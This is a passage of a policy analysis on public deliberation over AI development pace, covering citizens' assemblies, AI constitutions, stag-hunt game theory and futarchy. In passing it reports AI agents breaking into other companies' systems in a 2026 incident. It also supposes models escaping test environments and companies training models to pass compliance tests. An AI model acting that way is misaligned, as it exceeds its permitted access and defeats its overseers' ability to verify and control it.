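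Polis can handle questions about AI development strategies. After the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the Collective Intelligence Project opened a separate Polis conversation to map views on what to do next. Anyone who visited its website could join, and the organisers said that the results could not be fully representative. For its exercise on how chatbots should behave, by contrast, the organisation used a balanced sample and had a company ready to train a model on the answers.

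A company can defend consulting the public about its chatbot's rules and not about the pace of AI development. It controls what its chatbot says but not how fast its competitors move, and consulting people about something it cannot deliver would mislead them. This is a good reason not to ask users whether the whole industry should pause, but it is less convincing for decisions that a company makes alone. A company considering a delay to its next training run, for example, could ask a panel how long the delay should be or what tests to complete before starting the run.

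Rules of behaviour can also affect the speed of AI development. For example, if AI systems are helping to build their successors, a rule that models must refuse such work would slow development. A participant could propose that rule in a consultation about chatbots, though a moderator might well remove the proposal as irrelevant.

### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it, with comments from the model and a few outside experts but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. She wants Anthropic to open the next revision to these users as part of a worldwide consultation.

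Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly why it did not repeat the 2023 process on a larger scale. One plausible reason is that the new constitution is a long, reasoned document, which is hard to assemble from votes on single sentences. The company may also have thought that some parts, such as how Claude should respond when humans try to correct or stop it, depend on technical judgements about safety.

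Neither reason would have prevented Anthropic from showing a representative panel one or more drafts and asking for objections. Panel members can judge a document without writing it, and they can leave technical questions to experts while still deciding, for example, how far Claude should defer to its users.

### Frazier's council

Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a public body to choose among finished constitutions for AI models. Its 100 members, Americans selected by lottery, would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models trained to follow one of the three, though companies could forgo these contracts and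 train their models differently.

The main attraction of Frazier's proposal is that a company would face consequences for ignoring the public. The federal government can already set conditions on the values of the models it buys. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Frazier would give a similar power to randomly selected citizens, who would serve fixed terms so that companies would find it harder to lobby them over many years.

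The first council could only select from constitutions that others submitted, though later councils could also amend. Companies could submit constitutions that differed mostly in tone, while campaigners would need 100,000 signatures to add a real alternative. The companies would therefore still control much of the choice. It would be better if the first council could also reject every submission or demand specific changes, and if research organisations received money to write competing texts.

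The briefing is another weak point because experts in government and industry would compile it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably vet it. In South Korea's consultation on two nuclear reactors, each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook. Similarly, the council could have critics of AI companies write part of the material and choose some of the speakers.

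A hundred people is also a small sample for such an important choice. If the council split 55 to 45, another lottery could easily produce the opposite majority. Frazier could enlarge the council or require more than a bare majority. The two-year term may be harder to fix, because people with demanding jobs or young children would be more likely to decline. Good pay and part-time service would help.

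CAISI would have to find out whether models followed the constitutions. Frazier thinks constitutions are very effective, but a purchasing rule needs a test that a company can fail. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that check its models against many parts of the Model Spec, so such tests are at least possible. An independent tester would need to write its own tests and keep some secret, since a company could otherwise train its models to pass them.

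A company could also train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else. Frazier accepts this and expects large firms and other customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard. Some probably would, but people who use a free chatbot have little bargaining power and might not benefit from the council's choice.

The council would have no say over the pace of development. A company could train its models as fast as it liked and still win contracts, as long as the models followed an approved constitution. Congress could also require suppliers to wait for a set period between training a model and using it to build the next one, and a council could recommend how long. Frazier does not propose this, and companies would find it much harder to accept, because a delay would cost them more than changing how their models behave.

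## Citizens' assemblies on AI, from a Swiss region to a proposed global body

Frazier's council is only a proposal, but randomly selected citizens have already met to discuss AI. In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing it at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. They made proposals about jobs, labels and research funding, but none about how fast anyone should build more powerful models. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly to consider that question.

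### Forty residents at a Swiss university

EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in sortition, designed the process. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position.

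About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of all survey respondents, and 7 per cent placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11 per cent. The weighted draw overcorrected for education, lowering the share of graduates to 37.5 per cent, and raised the share on the right to 8 per cent. But a lottery cannot correct for characteristics the organisers do not measure. Only one in forty of the people they wrote to volunteered, and the members turned out to be unusually regular voters.

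On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, explained how AI works. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The next day the assembly members heard more from Salathé and from Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technological competence in Swiss politics. They then drafted issues and voted on which mattered most, leaving eight clusters. Two weeks later they reduced the eight to five, wrote objectives for each, and edited their proposals together on a large screen, voting where they had to choose.

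The organisers count 20 proposals, though their English translation lists 19. The main ones were

- a federal office for AI, and lasting funds for Swiss AI research;
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, with more help for people changing careers;
- a label for work made by humans, and stronger copyright;
- an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance;
- a federal task force against cybercrime.

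The members named EPFL among the institutions that should receive research money. EPFL's AI Center had organised the assembly, paid for part of it and provided a leading speaker. This does not mean that anyone steered the members, and in an exit survey they gave EPFL high marks for neutrality. They may also have arrived with this view, since 57 per cent of the survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. But an institution that could gain from an assembly's advice should not also be its main teacher. People would object if Google had run an assembly that recommended more money for Google.

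Like the participants in Meta's forums, the Swiss members also became more favourable to AI.

### Why the Swiss members did not discuss pace

In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted limits on how far AI systems could make decisions on their own. Yet none of their proposals would slow the development of more powerful models.

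The members could have raised it, because they chose their own issues. They probably concentrated on what Swiss authorities could do, and Switzerland has no developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic for those authorities to restrain. The speakers' subjects, including Swiss AI projects and data security, also directed attention to national policy. An open mandate is therefore not enough to get an assembly's views on AI development strategies. Members also need to hear about the strategies and believe that someone can act on what they say.

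It is unclear whether anyone will respond to the assembly's report. In EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers offer the report as a "compass for policymakers", but it records no promise by any authority to respond.

Taiwan's government did act on an assembly's proposals in 2024, when scammers were using deepfake advertisements to impersonate well-known people. Tang recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten. A member had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further. An AI model combined the proposals from 44 groups, and 85 per cent of members agreed with the result, while the rest said they could live with it. Legislators from several parties backed the measures, and Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

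This account comes from someone who ran the ministry responsible, and the assembly may not deserve credit for the whole fall. The result is still impressive. But few people will publicly defend scam advertisements, and Taiwan has much more power to regulate the platforms that showed them to its own citizens than to control how fast American companies train their models.

Local panels on AI have also met in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah. No citizens' assembly seems to have been asked to choose between racing, pacing, pausing and prohibiting frontier AI.

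### A witness for two races

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Ending the international race would remove the main argument against binding American rules, which is that they would let China win.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people often call such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only when he expects someone else to do so. In Landemore and Tang's version, the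 stag is an AI frontier that developers pace for long enough to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

If they are right, the hunters need assurance, not force, to cooperate. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust them, and a rival government has even less reason. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

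Landemore has proposed several versions of this idea. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed that the United Nations commission an assembly, with separate groups to design and govern it. An article published by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, says that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed directors with one. That assembly would have had legal power over OpenAI, whereas the proposed global assembly would address all AI companies without having power over any of them.

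It is unclear what a hundred or a thousand lay people could witness, since they could not inspect a training run and would depend on evaluators for the facts. They could be more useful in setting the thresholds that evaluators apply, which companies now set for themselves. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk is acceptable and at reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, but are too slow and have too little expertise to diagnose a technical incident. An assembly could also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

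Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance by sending their own inspectors to each other's sites, without relying on a neutral party. If the United States and China ever agreed to similar inspections for AI, they would have less need for an assembly to confirm the facts, though other countries might still want one.

### The stag hunt in numbers

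An invented example shows how much assurance two countries would need. Each chooses either to pace its AI development or to race. The table gives the value of each outcome to country A, then to country B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. A's expected payoff is 4p if it paces and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it races, so A should pace only if p is above 2/3.

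If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will pace, racing is worth 2.6 and pacing 2.4, so A will race even though both countries would prefer to pace together. If a trusted witness raises A's estimate to 80 per cent, pacing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A will pace. Landemore and Tang hope an assembly could help to achieve this change.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for every probability p. Even if A were certain that B would pace, A would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so assurance about B's intentions cannot help.

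The proposal depends on each government valuing a shared slowdown above a lead of its own. A small preference for the slowdown may not be enough. If A values racing alone at 3.8, it would need to be about 91 per cent sure that B would slow down too. One government that prefers a lead of its own can also prevent a shared slowdown. If B expects A to race regardless, B gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it will race too, even if it would have preferred to cooperate.

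Verification can sometimes turn the game back into a stag hunt. Suppose racing alone would be worth 5 to A, but B might catch A early enough to start racing as well, which would leave A with 2. If the chance of this is more than one in three, the expected value of cheating falls below 4. But B must be able to catch up once it notices. If AI systems improve their successors quickly, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and evidence of cheating could arrive too late to matter.

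### Which game the governments are playing

Trump talks as if racing alone were worth 5. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) points out that even Amodei, who wants pacing, would not let democratic countries slow down by more than America's lead over China. That limit makes sense for a hunter who does not trust the others, but it would also suit someone who mainly wants to stay ahead.

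China's preferences are harder to read. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei wanted America to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, however, China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China may prefer a joint slowdown. It may also see that rules would mostly slow the leading country, and that calling for them in a speech doesn't commit it to anything.

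A government's preferences also depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it does not. A president who thinks the chance of losing control is 5 per cent values racing alone at 4.75 and faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who thinks the chance is 30 per cent values racing alone at 3.5 and faces a stag hunt. Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated. Better safety evidence might do more than an assembly to make a shared slowdown possible, because it could change what leaders want as well as what they expect of each other.

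The stag hunt comparison looks more plausible for the race between companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that some of his colleagues were also worried but had stopped questioning the race, according to Eunews. They seem to have lost faith that others would cooperate, as hunters in a stag hunt can. But Congress could bind all American companies with one law, which Amodei considers the most effective route. The race between companies therefore does not need a global assembly. The race between governments may need one, but the stag hunt comparison is weakest there.

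### Three tiers at three speeds

Landemore had explained in August how a worldwide process might work. She would prefer to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but fears there is no time. Her plan therefore has three tiers:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask an enormous number of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the companies' models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree.
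2. Participants from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed their conclusions into a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts, and the UN would convene it.

If AI develops faster than expected, there will at least be a draft. No government can match the companies' reach, since ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February. Meta also showed that something like the second tier is feasible when it held small-group online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022.

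Landemore's questions cover what AI is for, but not how fast to build it. A question about pace would be simple to add, but AI companies would then be asking the public whether to slow them down, and using their own models to summarise the replies. Landemore accepts that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the models are not neutral. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with the World Values Survey, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries covered. As a partial remedy, she proposes having several models debate so that their disagreements are recorded.

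That would help with one model's quirks but not with an interest all the companies share. I would want an independent body to write the questions and keep the original answers. It could also have people read a random sample of those answers to check the summary.

Landemore answers the worry about legitimacy by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those texts and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair defence of an imperfect start, provided there is time to improve it. If governments used the first draft to justify building superintelligence, the people it left out might never be able to correct it.

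### The Global Assembly of 2021

The final tier has a precedent in the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers chose locations around the world by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates there, and a second lottery selected 100 members. They met online for about eleven weeks, with interpreters and local hosts who helped people without a computer or a good connection. During the process, the assembly presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow.

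So it is possible to bring a rough sample of humanity together for serious discussion, even when many members have little money or schooling. Getting governments to listen is harder, and there is little sign that the declaration affected the negotiations. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up, again with climate as its first subject.

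The UN now has places where an assembly on AI could report. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A coalition called Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of this work. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local groups.

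Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a more modest option of regional citizens' panels that comment on scientific reports or prepare for summits. Such panels could tell the UN's scientists which risks people most want studied. Governments might accept them more readily than a new global body, though the panels would not decide how fast AI is developed.

### Asking people through AI, or simulating them

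Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI could let tens of thousands of people take part in an assembly while keeping the small-group discussions, because models can combine what the groups say. It says this would fix the poor representativeness of small assemblies. A group of 40 is too small for precise percentages, but a random sample of 1,000 already has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and 100,000 volunteers could be less representative than that sample. Tang says that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tend to reach the same conclusions. Giving more people a say is the better reason to enlarge assemblies.

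AI can also take part in the discussion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports on a workshop in Seoul where builders and researchers compared tools for this. In one tool, Habermolt, an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. The user can read what the agent said and correct it. Some participants warned that an AI interviewer has real power because it chooses what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses a chatbot to collect policy ideas, accepts an AI summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Landemore's first tier could adopt the same rule with little extra work.

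In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each of them. The agents predicted the interviewees' answers to a standard social survey about 85 per cent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Organisers could use such agents to find confusing questions or anticipate objections before the real participants arrive.

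Simulated participants would be a bad substitute for real ones. Predicting someone's present answers is easier than predicting how a week of testimony would change them. A company could also run a simulated assembly many times and publish the version it liked. Most importantly, the agents do not bear the risk and cannot consent to it for anyone else. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise replacing real participation with simulated voices. The practitioners in Seoul were also doubtful, and thought AI might help more by improving how assembly members deliberate than by simulating a larger crowd.

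Fifty-seven of those practitioners voted in a Polis poll at the end of the day. The most widely shared view was that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives. A dispute over the pace of frontier AI would involve many such incentives.

### Lafont's objection to following the few

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes an important democratic argument against giving assemblies power. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but assemblies are held so that members can study the evidence and change their minds. By the end, they may no longer think like the people they represent. Following their conclusions changes little if the public already agrees, and otherwise requires everyone else to accept a conclusion without having been through the reasoning behind it, which Lafont calls blind deference.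 Voters can remove a politician who disappoints them, but they have no such control over assembly members, whose role ends with the assembly.

Her argument is especially strong for a global assembly of 100, where each member would stand for about 80 million people. Suppose the members grew more favourable to AI, as the Swiss members did, and recommended a faster pace than most people wanted. A woman in Lagos who wanted AI to slow down would have good reason to read their arguments, but not to consider the question settled.

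Tang, a supporter, concedes that most people would never be invited, and wants other venues where they can take part and inform the assembly. Landemore, also a supporter, would add referendums. Combining an assembly with a referendum worked in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. But no worldwide electorate exists to ratify a global assembly's advice, and many governments would not allow a free vote in their own countries.

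They can also say that people already defer blindly to a few executives, who are less representative than a group chosen by lottery. I think this is right, and a good reason to prefer an assembly to the present arrangement, but not to make its answer binding. Lafont supports assemblies that challenge officials or start a wider debate, so her objection would largely not apply to an advisory global assembly. Such an assembly's role as a witness would also be easier to defend if it published the evidence so that outsiders could check its conclusions.

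### Nobody to enforce the answer

Landemore compares the force of her global constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, and many countries that endorse it violate it daily, but governments and campaigners cite it, and offenders' reputations suffer. She admits that this influence took decades to grow, but the people who want to pace AI are worried about the next few years.

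In a true stag hunt, the lack of enforcement would matter less, since countries that trusted each other would not want to cheat. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, damage to a country's reputation would have to reduce that value by more than 1 to make a difference. Landemore suggests stronger penalties, including exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential supplies of chips. If these lowered the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, the game would again be a stag hunt.

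It is hard to see who would impose them on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan manufactures the chips and the Netherlands makes machines needed to produce them, so a coalition that included both would have some leverage. But Taiwan relies on American help against China and would be very reluctant to use that leverage.

Governments could start with their own spending. Frazier would use federal purchasing to give weight to his council's choices, and a group of smaller countries could similarly refuse to buy models from companies that exceeded an assembly's risk thresholds. This would put some pressure on companies without requiring US or Chinese consent, though a company might well give up those sales if it thought it was about to build superintelligence.

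### Members who cannot speak freely

A global assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and 4 from the United States. The White House would probably not consider it credible, and the Chinese members might be unable to contradict their government safely. People from China took part in the 2021 assembly, but its subject was climate change, on which Beijing officially favoured international cooperation. The pace of AI is more sensitive, and local recruiters would need the authorities to tolerate their work.

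Organisers could protect members to some extent by using secret ballots and keeping their names private. They could also publish the results with and without members from countries where speech is not free. If all 17 Chinese members voted as their government wished, a motion it opposed would need 51 of the other 83 votes (61 per cent) to win a majority, so they could defeat a close motion but not one with overwhelming support elsewhere.

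Leaving Chinese citizens out would be worse, because they face the same risks as everyone else and Beijing could easily dismiss an assembly that excluded them. But their presence would do little to reassure an American president, who needs to know what the Chinese government will do. Chinese leaders likewise learn little about American policy from American public opinion. In September, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and later that month their president signed an accord that did nothing to slow it.

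## Separating what people want from what the evidence shows

Anyone who chooses a pace for AI development, whether an assembly, a parliament or a president, has to judge what each strategy would probably lead to and how much each outcome matters. Even if 90 per cent of voters want a company to release a model, their support does not make it less likely to go wrong. Evaluators may put the chance of disaster at 3 per cent, but whether that is too high also depends on how much the possible outcomes matter.

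### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two judgements fit together.

| Strategy | Chance of catastrophe | Delay to AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6% | None |
| Pacing | 3% | 3 years |
| Pause | 2% | 10 years |

Let c be the value of avoiding one percentage point of catastrophe risk, and d the harm from delaying the benefits by one year. Pacing avoids three points compared with full speed but takes three years longer, so it is better if c is greater than d. A pause avoids only one more point than pacing and takes seven more years, so it is better than pacing only if c is greater than 7d.

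Now suppose experts revise the risk under a pause to 0.5 per cent, perhaps because they think ten years would be long enough to learn how to control very capable models. A pause then avoids 2.5 percentage points more risk than pacing for the same seven years, and the threshold falls to 7d ÷ 2.5, or 2.8d.

The ratio of c to d is the number of years a person would wait to avoid one point of risk. The best strategy depends on it as follows:

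| Years a person would wait per point | Best strategy if a pause leaves 2% risk | Best strategy if a pause leaves 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Full speed | Full speed |
| 1 to 2.8 | Pacing | Pacing |
| 2.8 to 7 | Pacing | Pause |
| Over 7 | Pause | Pause |

The experts' disagreement over which estimate is right matters only to people who would wait between 2.8 and 7 years, because everyone else would make the same choice under either estimate.

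The public can decide how long it is willing to wait, but not how much a pause would reduce the risk, how long it would delay new medicines, or whether developers in other countries would continue. Evidence on these points would sometimes make a vote unnecessary. If a pause drove the work to less careful developers abroad and the risk rose to 4 per cent, a pause would be both slower and more dangerous than pacing, so nobody who dislikes delay and disaster would have a reason to choose it. If the risk under a pause were 2 per cent, however, no experiment could show that someone willing to wait at most five years for each percentage point of risk removed is wrong to prefer pacing.

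The exchange rate between risk and delay also depends partly on facts. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, avoiding one percentage point of risk saves about 80 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay means 15 million more deaths. Counting lives alone, c is then about 5.3 times d, which favours pacing at the higher estimate and a pause at the lower one. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, c is about 13 times d, which favours a pause at both estimates. Medical forecasters can estimate the share of deaths AI would prevent, but whether to count people who have not been born yet, or to give more weight to the young, is a value judgment.

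### Deciding what to count

The example includes only catastrophe and delay. Someone who worries most about losing work, or about one company becoming too powerful, would say it leaves out the most important outcome, and leaving an outcome out of the analysis has the same effect as giving it no weight.

The US National Research Council addressed this problem in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. Federal agencies' risk analyses sometimes gave decision-makers little help. The Council recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which officials, analysts and people with a stake in the decision first discuss what could be lost and which questions need answers. Without this discussion, even excellent research may address the wrong question. Analysts then do the studies, and discussion of the results may lead them to do more.

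The roles of lay people and experts overlap in this process. Lay participants help choose assumptions where data are lacking, and experts take part in the discussion throughout. The National Academies defend this overlap on the grounds that describing a risk involves "value-laden judgments" at every step, from defining the problem to summarizing the results. But they also want to protect analysts from political and other pressure to change their findings.

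The process relies on "interested and affected parties", which is a drawback for AI. OpenAI can send staff to every meeting, while a patient waiting for a drug or a student about to look for a first job probably will not attend. The Council recommended money for people who could not otherwise afford to attend, which would help, as would adding some people by lottery. In response to complaints about delay, it said that misunderstanding a problem can cause far longer delays. This is plausible, but the National Academies admit that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples.

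Organisers can also narrow a decision by limiting the options. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that experts drew up the proposals for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on cutting emissions, and seem to have left out radical ones such as a carbon tax of £500 a tonne. He proposes publishing the shortlist well in advance and letting people with a stake force organisers to add any feasible option. An assembly on AI would need that rule if its shortlist offered only light or slightly heavier pacing.

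### Asking citizens for an exchange rate

Most people don't have time to master AI safety, but letting experts choose among AI development strategies gives everyone else less power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general problem for democracies, which need a division of labour but also promise political equality.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* (2015) that citizens remain "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims, including the trade-offs where aims conflict, and everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. In the example, citizens would set the values of c and d, and officials with expert advice would work out whether those values meant pacing or a pause. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) sums up the idea as voting on values but not on policies. On that reading,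 a referendum on pausing AI would be a mistake because voters would be choosing a policy.

Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano’s Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that Christiano expects citizens to choose their aims mostly by picking between packages that parties and civic groups put together. This would not work well for AI at present because no party has told American voters how many years of delay it would accept for a given reduction in risk. A panel that studied only this trade-off would give a much clearer answer.

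Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue the public's aims, even if citizens could not tell whether the experts were doing so. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence. He now looks for those grounds partly in chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a politician or journalist, who can explain some of it to voters. Rival experts also have reason to speak up when a party relies on bad science. With frontier AI, the chain can fail at the first step, because sometimes only people who work for the company that ran a test have seen the result.

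Ivanković argues that people can also misstate their own values, because wording affects their answers as it does in opinion polls. A panel might accept a risk described as a 97 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe but reject the same risk described as a 3 per cent chance of suffering one. Organisers can check for this with a split-sample experiment, in which each half of the panel gets a different wording. If the two halves disagree, they should discuss why before anyone treats the answer as the public's view.

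### Experts first, then a panel

Birch has worked out the most detailed procedure, designed for decisions about beings that may be able to suffer, such as crabs, unresponsive patients and possibly future AI systems. Scientists first judge whether there is a realistic chance of suffering. A panel of about 150 citizens chosen by lottery then decides what precautions would be proportionate. Panel members hold their discussions in groups of 10 to 25.

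Birch wants to avoid what he calls "the tyranny of expert values". In March 2020, epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools. Their advice depended on a judgement that protecting hospitals and vulnerable adults outweighed the harm to children. Birch objects that nobody had asked the public to make this trade-off, though he does not claim that the epidemiologists judged it wrongly. He thinks leaving it to professional ethicists would have been no better, because they can explain a conflict of values but have no authority to resolve it for everyone.

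The panel applies four tests to each proposal:

1. It must be permissible in principle. Lawyers explain which rights it would restrict, and the panel rules out anything too far from shared moral values.
2. It must be adequate, meaning that it cuts the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would. Experts estimate the reduction and citizens decide what is acceptable.
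3. It must be reasonably necessary, with no harms or costs beyond those needed to achieve adequacy.
4. It must be consistent with how society treats other risks, including any new danger that the precaution itself creates.

The tests work well on the invented numbers if the panel will accept a 3 per cent risk. Pacing is then adequate, and the extra seven years of a pause are unnecessary. But if the panel will accept no more than 1 per cent, no strategy meets that limit at the original estimates, so the adequacy test requires the largest available reduction. A pause then passes and pacing fails, even if most members would wait only five years to avoid one percentage point of risk and a pause adds seven. The members could avoid this result by raising their limit, or by arguing under the fourth test that the delay is itself a serious danger. It would be simpler to ask them how much delay they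 would accept, as Christiano's approach implies.

Birch also wants experts to use standard phrases for probabilities. On the British government scale he discusses, anything up to 5 per cent is a "remote chance", though he doubts that one in twenty is remote. If experts put the probability at 3 per cent under pacing but disagreed over whether it was 2 or 0.5 per cent under a pause, a panel that heard only "remote chance" would miss the disagreement. For AI, experts should give the panel numbers, with ranges.

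Elected representatives could accept, amend or overturn the panel's recommendation. But Birch thinks a referendum could be justified as a last resort if, for example, a panel recommended a moratorium and the government had won an election on a promise to invest in AI.

### Betting on the consequences

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets predict which policies would raise it. A policy would become law if a market clearly estimated that it would increase expected welfare.

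For a pause on AI, traders could buy a contract that would pay out according to national welfare in, say, 2040 if the government adopted the pause, and refund their money if it did not. A second contract would cover welfare without a pause, and the government would compare the two prices. Traders who knew little would tend to lose money and drop out, while anyone who noticed a mistake in the price could profit by correcting it. Hanson points out that prediction markets have beaten opinion polls in US elections and Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

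But those markets settled their bets fairly soon. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI would kill everyone, so traders would have little reason to let that outcome affect the price. Hanson also acknowledges that markets can misprice long shots, which is a serious problem if the dispute is over whether the probability is 2 or 3 per cent. Prices could also mislead if traders expected a government to pause AI only after a terrible accident. They would then predict low welfare with a pause, even though the pause would not have caused the accident.

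The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. Whoever chose the measure of welfare would have to decide how to weigh income against health, leisure and equality, and so would have to settle most of the hard moral questions. Hanson (2013) considered 33 design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* and described the system as untried.

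Prediction markets could still help with narrower questions, such as whether another AI model will break out of a test environment within a year. Company employees would have a reason to reveal what they know, if their contracts allowed them to trade. But companies could afford to push prices in their favor, though this would be expensive if better-informed traders bet against them.

### Who acts after an incident

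None of these procedures is fast enough for an emergency. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, the August 2026 forum post that would have specialists diagnose incidents, points out that sharing the details of an attack with a large group may be dangerous. Officials would respond within limits an assembly had set in advance, and an assembly would review their conduct afterwards.

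This approach would have suited the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A few hundred citizens could have decided beforehand when a regulator may order a company to shut its agents down, but they could not usefully have examined server logs while the agents were still breaking into other companies' systems. The review is the weak point, because an assembly that has only the company's own account of what happened can review little of the company's conduct. It would also need an independent diagnosis.

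The procedures give the two judgements to different people:

| Proposal | Who estimates the consequences | Who decides what matters |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Analysts, on questions they agree with affected groups | Officials, informed by the same groups |
| Christiano | Experts, and the officials they advise | Citizens, mostly through parties and civic groups |
| Birch | Experts | A panel chosen by lottery, whose advice elected representatives can overturn |
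| Hanson | Traders in betting markets | Elected representatives, who define national welfare |
| *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* | Specialists | An assembly, before and after an incident |

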